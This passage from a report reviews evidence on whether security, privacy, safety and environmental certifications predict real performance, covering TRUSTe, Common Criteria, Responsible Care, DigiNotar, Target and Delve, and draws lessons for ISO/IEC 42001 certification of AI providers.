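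Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, made possible by weak checks. TRUSTe's membership history fits this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the later tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The early members were mostly respectable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and other companies could then use the seal's good reputation. The trend is rough because the 1998 members were judged by how their sites behaved years later.

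TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. The failure rate suggests some scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the applicants who failed were the ones who should have, and a required change might have been as small as a reworded paragraph. Edelman's figures on enforcement are harder to rebut. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

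TRUSTe told the public that it re-checked certified companies every year. In November 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped the annual check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

BBBOnLine's seal had stricter requirements and may have been the better one, but the market preferred the laxer seal. Applicants had to belong to the Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and meet about three dozen privacy rules. This work created a backlog, and the programme issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

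### Security seals that test the website

TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites told it. Some security companies instead sell seals based on testing, scanning a customer's website for weaknesses every day or every week. *Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 paper by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, evaluated ten such services and found the testing poor.

Researchers first matched 2,238 sites that had a seal with 2,238 sites of similar popularity and type that did not, then checked each for nine signs of good or bad security practice visible from outside. Six showed no clear difference between the groups. Sites with a seal were better at protecting cookies from malicious scripts (42% against 30%), but less likely to protect their forms against forged requests (6% against 12%) and slightly less likely to stop other sites from embedding their pages. Overall, having a seal was a very weak indicator of these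 practices.

The researchers then asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. They spent at most one working day on each site and found serious vulnerabilities in seven. At three of the four online shops in the group, they could order goods at prices they chose. Nine volunteers are a small and unusual sample, and nobody attacked sites without seals for comparison, but all nine had seals certifying them as secure. The request for permission itself exposed a flaw at another shop. It contained the word "don't", and the apostrophe caused an error in the shop's database, a classic sign that an attacker could send the database commands.

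Researchers built an online shop with 12 deliberate flaws and bought security seals or got free trials for it from eight providers. The best provider found five of the 11 flaws it looked for, and two providers found none. Three commercially available scanners found five or six of 11.

The seals could even help attackers. Most providers hide the seal if a customer fails to fix a flaw in time, so an attacker can look for vulnerable sites by watching for seals that disappear. Over two months, Van Goethem and colleagues saw seals disappear from 333 sites.

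Testing the product is therefore not enough to make a certificate informative. An automated scan costs little and rarely finds anything that would embarrass a paying customer, so providers have little reason to test more thoroughly. A certifier that ran ten standard prompts through an AI system once a year could truthfully advertise direct testing, but it would learn very little about the system.

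### Certified products and later flaws

Common Criteria, an international scheme, is at the other extreme. A manufacturer states what security its product provides, and a laboratory spends months or years checking the claim, sometimes at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The product then receives an assurance level, which is higher the more closely it was examined.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, used software to check 5,356 current and expired certificates against a public database of vulnerabilities. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of them, or about 7%. The true share must be higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that rate is probably too high for certified products as a whole, since products tend to enter the database when someone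 finds a flaw in them.

The study covers only certified products, so it can show whether more scrutiny goes with fewer problems among them, but not whether they are safer than uncertified ones. The assurance level had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.02). It was modestly related to their severity (−0.28), with milder flaws at higher levels. The links with severity were slightly stronger for some individual requirements, including test coverage (−0.33) and the search for vulnerabilities (−0.34).

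Correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained, and vendors tend to seek different levels for different kinds of product. A firewall and an operating system would have different flaws even if the same laboratory examined both equally closely. Still, the correlations are independent evidence, based on actual flaws, that products examined more closely tend to have less serious failures.

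Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of this analysis because the industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. Smartcards have still had serious flaws. For example, a library that generated encryption keys on certified chips, and was used on Estonian identity cards, produced keys that attackers could break. The researchers linked 16 certificates directly to this flaw and found 119 others that referred to those 16.

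In the follow-up paper *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) identified about a dozen certified components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. One bad component can therefore undermine hundreds of certificates at once. AI companies that build on the same few large models are in a similar position. Many certified companies could fail at the same time after years without problems, so a low past failure rate is weaker evidence than it would be if their failures were independent.

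Product certifications can also leave weaknesses outside their scope. The evaluators of one certified network camera assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network, so they probably never tested the camera against one. Janovsky and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that manufacturers sometimes narrow the scope instead of fixing the product. Some manufacturers argued that flaws discovered later were outside the scope, and kept their reasons confidential.

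### Why breach counts mislead

Counts of reported breaches can make an organisation with good security look worse, because it detects more of its intrusions. Suppose intruders get into a certified company and an uncertified one ten times each. The certified company keeps logs, because its certificate requires them, and notices and reports eight intrusions. The uncertified company notices and reports three. A researcher who counts reported breaches would conclude that the certified company is nearly three times as likely to suffer one. The opposite bias can also occur, if certified companies conceal breaches to protect their certificates.

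Public breach reports usually don't give researchers enough detail to tell whether a control covered by the certificate failed or the attackers went through a department outside its scope. In the first half of 2026, only 24% of American breach notices explained how the attackers got in, the lowest share on record, according to *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit.

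A convincing study of ISO/IEC 27001 would need the date and scope of each certificate. It would also need breach records for certified organisations, from before and after certification, and for similar organisations that never sought it. Databases of accredited certificates could supply some of the dates and scopes. The breach records would probably have to come from insurers or regulators, who see incidents that never become public.

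Researchers could eventually study AI certificates better than they have studied security certificates. From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. If the authorities also record which providers hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and for which systems, researchers could compare the incidents reported by certified and uncertified providers. Collecting that information from the start would take much less work than reconstructing it ten years later.

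### What the more promising schemes have in common

Cyber Essentials and HITRUST prescribe particular controls against known methods of attack. TRUSTe, at least in its early years, mainly required a site to have a privacy policy, so a site with a bad policy could still qualify. ISO/IEC 42001 requires much more than TRUSTe did, but it is much more flexible than Cyber Essentials or HITRUST. HITRUST argues that flexible standards let companies do the minimum or misjudge their own risks. HITRUST sells a competing product, but its argument is sound, and there is no breach data on ISO/IEC 27001, the flexible standard with the longest record in security, that would counter this argument.

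The thoroughness of the checks also seems to matter. Common Criteria laboratories examine a product for months, and products that faced more demanding tests tended to have less severe flaws. The scans behind the web seals were quick and missed more than half of the planted flaws. Cyber Essentials could better isolate the effect of thoroughness, because its two levels require the same five controls and differ mainly in whether an assessor inspects the machines. An insurer with enough customers at both levels could compare their claims to estimate what the inspection adds, although firms that pay for the Plus audit may already be more careful.

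A less flattering explanation for the pattern is that the results depend on who measured them and how. The most favourable figures, 92% and 99.62%, come from organisations that run or sell the schemes, while the worst results come from university researchers who tested the websites themselves. HITRUST counts the breaches that its members report. TRUSTe's seal might have looked excellent by that measure, and HITRUST's record might look more ordinary if outsiders attacked a sample of its certified environments for a day each.

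Specific controls will also be harder to write for AI. Cyber Essentials could specify five controls because security specialists broadly agreed on how common attacks work and could check whether a laptop had last month's update. Pellworth's certifier has no comparable list of the ways ranking software treats people unfairly, and no agreed test for each.

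## Injuries and pollution before and after certification

Injuries and pollution are easier to study than security breaches because the records are better. Many governments require employers to report serious accidents, and the US government has collected figures on toxic releases from individual factories since 1987. Researchers can often compare the same site before and after certification, which helps them separate selection effects from improvements that follow certification.

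### Workplace safety

OHSAS 18001 is the forerunner of ISO 45001, the current international standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires certain processes and sets no limit on how much harm may result. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with government injury data for individual American workplaces. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

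They also improved after certification. The study estimates that certification reduced the total number of cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. The researchers paired certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek a certificate. They then compared how much each group changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, suppose injuries fell from 50 to 36 a year at the certified workplaces and from 50 to 45 at their matches. Without certification, we would expect the certified group to have had 45 injuries too, so the estimate is that certification prevented nine, or 20%.

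This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without certification. If a factory hires a new safety manager who replaces the dangerous machines and also applies for a certificate, the method attributes any resulting drop in injuries to the certificate. The American injury figures also come from employers, and a company proud of its certificate might become less willing to record minor injuries.

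The Danish study *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar ones between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, their risk was 15% lower, almost the same difference. The study also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

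The safety gap two years before certification may exist because safer workplaces are the ones that apply, or because workplaces improve while they prepare for the audit. The standard would deserve some credit for improvements made in preparation, but that work would have to start very early to explain a gap at that point. Selection seems the better explanation for most of the gap.

Certified workplaces were safer on average in both studies, so a buyer can draw the same conclusion from either. The results differ on whether getting certified reduces a company's injuries. The studies also count different kinds of harm in different countries, and nobody has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

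Results may also depend on the type of work. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. It improved more where operations were complex or tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. Sales growth, productivity and profits also rose. Good safety management may pay for itself, but companies may also tend to seek certificates when business is going well and they can afford new equipment.

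### Having a system and certifying it

The equivalent standard for the environment is ISO 14001. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, studied 7,899 American factories, mainly between 1995 and 2001. They separated having a management system from getting it certified, which most research on certificates doesn't do.

They could do this because factories reported where their ideas for cutting waste came from. If a factory credited internal audits or a formal employee suggestion scheme, for example, the researchers counted it as having a working system. They judged its performance by comparing its toxic waste with the amount expected for its size and industry, giving more weight to chemicals that were more toxic.

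King and colleagues found that certified factories were more likely to have a working system, and that factories with a system tended to improve the following year. They found no significant evidence that certification itself was associated with improvement, but they warn that most certificates were only a few years old, which made any later improvement hard to detect. Certified factories also produced more waste than their peers, the opposite of the selection effect in workplace safety. Dirtier factories were more likely to set up a system, and among factories that had one, the dirtier were more likely to certify it. King and colleagues suggest that dirtier factories had more to gain from the system and more need to show customers they were trying.

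Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) both found that factories certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describe these studies as the most systematic comparisons over time.

King and colleagues consider Potoski and Prakash's result consistent with their own, because Potoski and Prakash did not separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of the management system behind it. If a factory with a certified system and a factory with an uncertified system each cut their waste by 10%, and a factory with no system cuts none, the uncertified factories average only 5%. The certified factory looks better than that average even though its certificate added nothing.

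A certificate is useful to a buyer who can't see inside the factories, because certified factories are more likely to have a working system. But a factory that already has a good system may not become any cleaner by paying for an audit. That factory is the closest match to a company that truthfully declares its own conformity, though the match is inexact because the researchers did not check whether the uncertified systems met ISO 14001 or whether their owners had declared anything.

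King and colleagues also point out that if a standard contains practices that help, weak performers have the most to gain from adopting it, and many of them will. Certification then no longer indicates good performance. If a useful AI management standard helps companies with poor controls more than companies with good ones, a hospital could likewise find that certified suppliers are still worse than uncertified ones, even though they are improving faster.

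### Certificates and daily practice

A company can write procedures to satisfy its auditors, then ignore the procedures for the rest of the year. Organisational researchers call this decoupling, and King and colleagues cite earlier work on companies that adopted long-term incentive programmes without really using them. Outside audits make decoupling harder, but they cannot stop a company from dropping its procedures once the auditors leave.

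The American factory data are mildly reassuring on this point, because certified factories tended to have systems that led to changes in production. The data do not show how closely staff followed the procedures from day to day, or how many certified factories lacked such systems.

Pressure from customers could make the problem worse. Ford, General Motors and Toyota had announced that they would favour certified suppliers. Car-industry suppliers were much more likely than other factories to get certified, but no more likely to have a working system. King and colleagues measured the systems in that analysis before 1995, when ISO 14001 certification had barely started, so it is unclear whether suppliers got certificates only for show or later built or improved their systems to satisfy the carmakers. The same uncertainty applies to the AI suppliers that Microsoft requires to be certified. Resolving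 it would require comparing their practices before and after certification.

*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found that certified workplaces scored higher than uncertified ones on both systematic processes and the substance of their safety work. But the workplaces rated themselves, and people who have just been through an audit can probably describe their procedures well whether or not they follow them. The Danish accident records, which do not depend on managers' ratings, showed no further improvement after certification.

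### Responsible Care under self-assessment

Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, moved from self-declared conformity to outside certification, so it is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the two. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the programme in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

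Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, emergencies, transport and other matters, but set no limits on how much a company could pollute. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could in theory have met it by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. For at least the first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

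*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used data on 3,606 plants to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members tended to be larger and better known, and they emitted more than expected for their size and line of business. After the programme began, they improved more slowly than non-members.

The last finding is the least certain. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time, a method that measures the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

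Toxic emissions from the whole industry, weighted by how dangerous the chemicals were, fell by almost half over the decade. A typical member could therefore have truthfully advertised a large reduction. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017, but without a figure for non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

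Outsiders had trouble finding out what members were doing. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, called 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered all nine questions. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

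### Accidents at the same companies

The programme's record looks better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, while members were still assessing themselves. It estimates that membership reduced by 69% the likelihood of an accident that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital.

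That is a large effect for a programme without outside auditors. The figures below are from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*.

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, as recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, as recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, as estimated by the model | 1.32 |
| The same member plants without the programme, as estimated by the model | 4.31 |

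Members had more accidents than non-members. The 69% is the difference between the last two rows, and the last row is an estimate for members' plants without Responsible Care. By that estimate, they would have been nearly four times as dangerous as non-members' plants.

To make that estimate, the researchers needed something that affected whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had. They chose the share of a company's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a high share could join at little extra cost. The choice is sensible because the equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does little to prevent falls or explosions. But plants that release these pollutants may also be more dangerous places to work. The researchers tried to allow for this with other data but could not rule it out entirely.

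The estimate is also imprecise because the data include only 304 accidents in 23,780 yearly plant records. When the researchers used matching instead, the estimated reduction shrank from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year to 0.66. Measured against members' recorded rate, that is a fall of roughly 30%, which is more plausible and still worthwhile. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The gains may have come early in the programme, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

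Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the same companies might have improved on accidents but not on pollution. Preventing an accident saves a company money on liability and insurance, and closer attention from managers can do a lot to prevent accidents at little cost. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and where the law does not limit a chemical, the company may gain nothing by releasing less of it. If they are right, a management programme works best against harms that would also hurt the company.

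### The switch to outside certification

In 2002 the association announced that members would need independent certification. Terry Yosie, the programme's vice president, told The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. His comment appeared in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article about Lenox's research. Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members could combine the audit with one for ISO 14001.

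*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results suggest that self-assessment was not the programme's main weakness. If it had been, members should have started to improve faster than non-members after 2005.

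In an early draft of the pollution study, members' emissions in pounds fell by significantly more than those of other plants after certification began. This comparison can mislead because members started with higher emissions. If a member goes from 200 tonnes to 160 and a non-member from 100 to 80, the member has cut twice as many tonnes, but both have cut emissions by 20%. In the draft's simplest percentage comparison, the two groups' emissions fell at about the same rate. A more detailed analysis found tentative evidence that members did better in 2009 and 2010, so any benefit may have been delayed.

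The accident study is weaker evidence than its 10,315 yearly plant records suggest. If accidents were as rare as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, those records would include only about 130 accidents. Split evenly among members and non-members, before and after the change, that is about 33 accidents in each of the four groups. With so few, even if certification had halved members' accidents, a researcher would have only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

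There are other reasons not to dismiss auditing. The programme introduced audits along with a new management system and a new security code, so the studies measured the combined effect of all three. According to Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for certification to add. The auditors also checked management systems rather than emissions. In Gujarat, where outside audits did reduce pollution, the auditors measured emissions and reported the results to a regulator.

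American regulators may have eased their scrutiny of Responsible Care members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief*, found that members received fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. If certification adds an auditor who reviews documents but reduces visits from inspectors who can impose fines, a plant could face less pressure than before. An agency considering fewer inspections for certified AI companies should first check whether certification predicts fewer problems.

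Responsible Care does seem to have helped the industry in another way. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. This protection was a large part of what the companies wanted, and a programme can provide it without reducing pollution.

### What carries over to AI

In these studies, certified workplaces in the United States and Denmark started out safer than their peers, while factories certified to ISO 14001 started out dirtier. Nobody has established which pattern AI companies follow, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the more careful ones are applying for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

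The contrast between accidents and pollution may be more useful. If Pellworth's ranking software crashes, customers complain and may leave, so Pellworth already has good reason to prevent crashes. If the software unfairly marks down a nurse with a career break, she bears most of the harm and probably never learns why she was rejected. Her case is closer to pollution than to a plant accident. The chemical industry's experience suggests that a management system would be more likely to reduce crashes than unfair rankings, unless a law or a customer makes unfairness expensive for Pellworth.

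The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI management standards. A broken arm was much the same injury in 1995 as in 2016, and employers have been counting such injuries for decades. AI harms are newer, people often disagree about whether a particular case counts, and there is no public register of, for example, job applicants whom software has wrongly rejected. A company may also change its product several times while one certificate is valid, whereas a factory may run the same equipment for years. King and Lenox noted that they were studying one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

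Severe AI incidents may also be too rare to study this way. Suppose 1% of AI companies have one in any given year, and certification prevents a fifth of them. A researcher who compared 400 certified companies with 400 similar uncertified ones would need nearly 90 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Counting something more common, such as upheld complaints, would be much faster. If uncertified companies averaged one upheld complaint a year each, and certification prevented a fifth of those, one year of records would be enough. The risk is that complaints and catastrophes have different causes. Responsible Care's members may well have reduced their accidents while doing no better than non-members on pollution, so a researcher who looked only at accidents would have overrated the programme.

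## Case reports of certified organisations that failed

Injury and pollution records can show whether certified companies did better than others, but they rarely show what an auditor missed. Investigations of single failures sometimes do, because investigators see the company's systems and occasionally its audit papers.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, small files that let a web browser confirm that a site such as Google is genuine. These are unrelated to the certificates that auditors issue. DigiNotar also supplied certificates for legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. Browsers around the world accepted its certificates, so anyone who could forge them could impersonate almost any website.

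*Evaluatie PKI* (IJzinga and Vlug, 2012), a review for two Dutch ministries, reports that an accredited auditor declared on 1 November 2010 that DigiNotar conformed to the European standard for companies of its kind, in a statement valid for three years. *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (OPTA, 2012), a decision by the Dutch telecoms regulator, identifies the audit firm as PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

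Seven and a half months later, on 17 June 2011, an intruder first broke into one of DigiNotar's public web servers, according to *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). The intruder reached the servers that produced the certificates on 1 July and forged the first certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after restoring an automatic check that had stopped working. Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates. In August someone used one of them to intercept traffic meant for Google from roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran.

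DigiNotar's weaknesses were fairly ordinary. In Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, Prins (2011) found that all the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one username and an easily cracked password gave access to all of them. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, and the public web servers ran outdated programs. An auditor touring the building would have seen excellent physical security, because DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a room shielded even against electronic eavesdropping, but the servers seem to have been reachable from its management network.

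Several organisations had some responsibility for catching such problems or dealing with them. The table is based mainly on IJzinga and Vlug.

| Organisation | Before the break-in | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Carried out internal audits | Told neither its auditor nor the authorities for almost six weeks |
| PwC, the auditor | Issued the three-year statement | Never expressly withdrew it; the statement lapsed when DigiNotar went bankrupt |
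| RvA, the accreditation body | Accredited the auditor | Reviewed the accreditation and left it in place |
| OPTA, the regulator | Relied on the auditor's statement; until 2011 it had about a third of one full-time post for this work | Ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September |
| Logius, which ran the government's certificate scheme | Had the latest audit reports and saw no reason to act | Planned to disconnect DigiNotar, then held off because important public services depended on it |

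PwC did not withdraw its statement, which was reasonable because it wanted to investigate first and Fox-IT had just started work. But OPTA struck DigiNotar off the register while the statement was still in force, and it based that decision on Fox-IT's findings, not on the audits.

### Why the auditor's silence proved little

People on a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argued over who was to blame. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, Schultze (2011) asked how PwC could have vouched for DigiNotar's controls. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, saw three possibilities: a company with major flaws could pass such an audit honestly, DigiNotar had hidden something from PwC, or PwC had done a poor job.

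IJzinga and Vlug's findings mostly support the idea that a company could pass the audit honestly. RvA had accredited the auditors to audit management systems, not to carry out technical IT audits. The auditors did sample some technical measures, but nothing required them to do so systematically. The European standard did not require regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. RvA checked that the audit scheme was testable and had enough support, but not whether it covered what users wanted from it. So RvA may have been right to leave the accreditation in place, since the auditor may have done everything the accreditation required.

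The other two explanations remain possible because the audit reports listed only departures from the standard. If a report didn't mention the weak password, even the authorities that held the reports could not tell whether the auditors had checked the password and been satisfied or had never looked at it.

DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee argued in the company's defence that no audit had criticised its use of a single Windows domain. OPTA replied that a security measure does not meet a standard merely because an auditor failed to criticise it. Dutch law presumed that a company which met the European standard also met most of the legal requirements, but OPTA ruled that the facts Fox-IT reported had overturned this presumption. The EU AI Act contains a similar presumption for harmonised standards, and a provider of high-risk AI that relies on it could lose it just as quickly after a serious incident.

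The Dutch scheme resembled AI certification in some details. It recommended a number of days for each audit, and some auditors took this as confirmation that they did not need to go into technical depth. The table of audit times in ISO/IEC 42006 could have the same effect. Issuers had weeks or months to correct departures from the standard, but configuring an important component properly sometimes took years. The issuers also paid their auditors. The auditors denied that this influenced them, and IJzinga and Vlug found no proof that it had, but suggested that the authorities consider hiring the auditors directly.

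IJzinga and Vlug also wanted a version of ISO/IEC 27001 for certificate issuers, with testable requirements, as Dutch healthcare already had. Canada's accreditation body later took a similar view about high-risk AI. IJzinga and Vlug argued that technical audits and penetration tests would make weaknesses like DigiNotar's less likely. This is probably right, but Prins mentions that another security firm already ran regular penetration tests for DigiNotar, so testing does not guarantee security either.

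### How Mozilla responded

Mozilla permanently removed DigiNotar from its software. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists the company's silence as one of the main reasons. Six weeks earlier, DigiNotar had revoked some of the forged certificates, including some for Mozilla's own add-ons site, without telling Mozilla. Few buyers have as much power over a supplier as browser makers had over DigiNotar. Other browser makers also dropped the company, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

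Mozilla then told all the other issuers to audit their systems, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach* (2011). *Burned by DigiNotar, Mozilla tells cert cops to audit security* (Goodin, 2011) reports that they had eight days to confirm that they were safe from the same kind of attack. Mozilla was therefore asking for self-declarations after an outside audit had failed to prevent a disaster. This made some sense because Mozilla asked about one specific danger and could remove any issuer that it caught lying.

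Deciding what to do about auditors was harder. When Schultze asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PwC's reports, Kathleen Wilson, who managed its list of issuers, answered "TBD". Schultze thought Mozilla might have done better to require audit documents beyond a one-page statement. A participant who had worked as an auditor doubted that outsiders could make much sense of those documents.

Lucas Adamski proposed a simpler rule that if an issuer passed an audit and was then compromised, Mozilla could stop accepting that auditor's work for six months. A second case would bring a one-year suspension, and a third a lifetime ban. The rule would sometimes punish a careful auditor for bad luck, but it would at least be enforceable, because outsiders can usually establish that a break-in happened, while they can hardly judge the quality of a confidential audit.

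### Target and the payment card standard

Companies that handle card payments have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and large ones have an outside assessor check them every year. The chief financial officer of the American retailer Target told the US Senate in written answers that the security firm Trustwave had certified the company as compliant on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*). Thieves were collecting card data from Target's tills by 27 November, 68 days later.

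The thieves had stolen a supplier's login details and used them to put malicious software on the tills. The software copied card data before Target's systems encrypted it. By 18 December the thieves had taken the details of about 40 million cards. They also took names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses for up to 70 million people. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) puts the total at as many as 110 million customers.

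Within days of the breach, Target hired Verizon to probe its network. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which obtained the confidential results, reports that an attacker inside the network could reach every till in every shop.

A large retailer is unlikely to have rebuilt its national network in the ten weeks before Christmas, so this weakness was probably there when Trustwave certified the company. Trustwave may have missed it, or may have seen the layout and judged that the standard allowed it. Verizon's task was easier in one respect, because it knew that a breach had just occurred.

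A common defence of the card standard is that no breached company has turned out to be fully compliant at the time of its breach. This may well be true, but it is much less reassuring than it sounds, because whoever reassesses compliance after a breach knows which systems the attackers used and has a strong reason to look for faults.

Suppose a standard has 200 requirements, and on any given day a conscientious company has an independent 99% chance of meeting each one. The chance that it meets all 200 is only about 13%. Investigators as thorough as those who examine a company after a breach would therefore find about 87% of such companies non-compliant, whether or not they had been attacked. To learn whether non-compliance causes breaches, investigators would have to examine companies without a breach just as closely and compare the results.

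The argument is only partly circular, because an investigator could in principle find that a breached company met every requirement, and some of the faults that investigators find did let the attackers in. But the argument does little to defend the value of the certificate. If Target was non-compliant in November, then either Trustwave was wrong in September or the company lapsed within ten weeks. In both cases, a bank relying on the annual assessment would have been misled.

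### The accusations against Delve

DigiNotar and Target had real systems that an auditor could have examined more closely. Delve, a start-up that sells software for automating compliance work, disputes accusations that are about whether the evidence existed at all.

Customers of the start-up Delve wanted documents such as ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data. DeepDelver's anonymous post *Delve* accuses the start-up of supplying fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened, and of writing auditors' conclusions for firms that simply approved them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, former customers wrote the post using a leaked spreadsheet, and they allege that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

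Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, Inc. reports. This is a fair point, since reports on the same criteria are bound to share a lot of wording, but templates would not explain records of a meeting that never took place. An investigator could probably settle that accusation by asking a sample of customers to name who attended the meetings in their files.

Some customers, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, have announced that they are moving to rival platforms. Their decisions show concern but do not prove the accusations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, published at the end of March 2026, still treats the claims as allegations. It warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones facing liability.

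Accreditation bodies may have little power over a case like Delve's. SOC 2 reports come from accounting firms, which are outside the ISO system of accreditation. Inc. also reports an accusation that Delve sent certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. If that is true of the ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, the firms that issued them have no accreditation to suspend.

An accreditation body would have difficulty detecting good forgeries, even at an accredited certifier. If Pellworth gave its certifier fabricated minutes and test results, an assessor who later read the certifier's file would find it complete. The certifier's auditors have a better chance because they can interview Pellworth's staff. They could ask two people separately what the management review decided about the ranking software, then compare both answers with the minutes.

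### Judging an incident at a company with an AI certificate

Suppose Pellworth holds an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a newspaper reports that Pellworth's ranking software marked down hundreds of nurses with career breaks. The article will probably mention the certificate. Whether the incident counts against the certificate depends on what investigators find.

| Finding | Where the assurance failed |
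|---|---|
| The certificate covers only Pellworth's support chatbot | Scope: buyers relied on a certificate that did not cover the product |
| Pellworth gave the auditors invented test results | Evidence, and perhaps the auditors' checks on it |
| Pellworth never assessed the effects on applicants, and the auditors didn't notice | The audit |
| Pellworth tested 12 applications with career breaks, rated the risk as low, and the auditors accepted this | Partly the audit, partly a standard that lets Pellworth set its own risk criteria |
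| Pellworth retrained the software a month after the audit | Timing: nobody checked the new version |

Scope is the easiest of these to check. For example, Amazon's 2024 certificate did not cover its image analysis service, so a failure of that service would not have been evidence about the quality of the audit.

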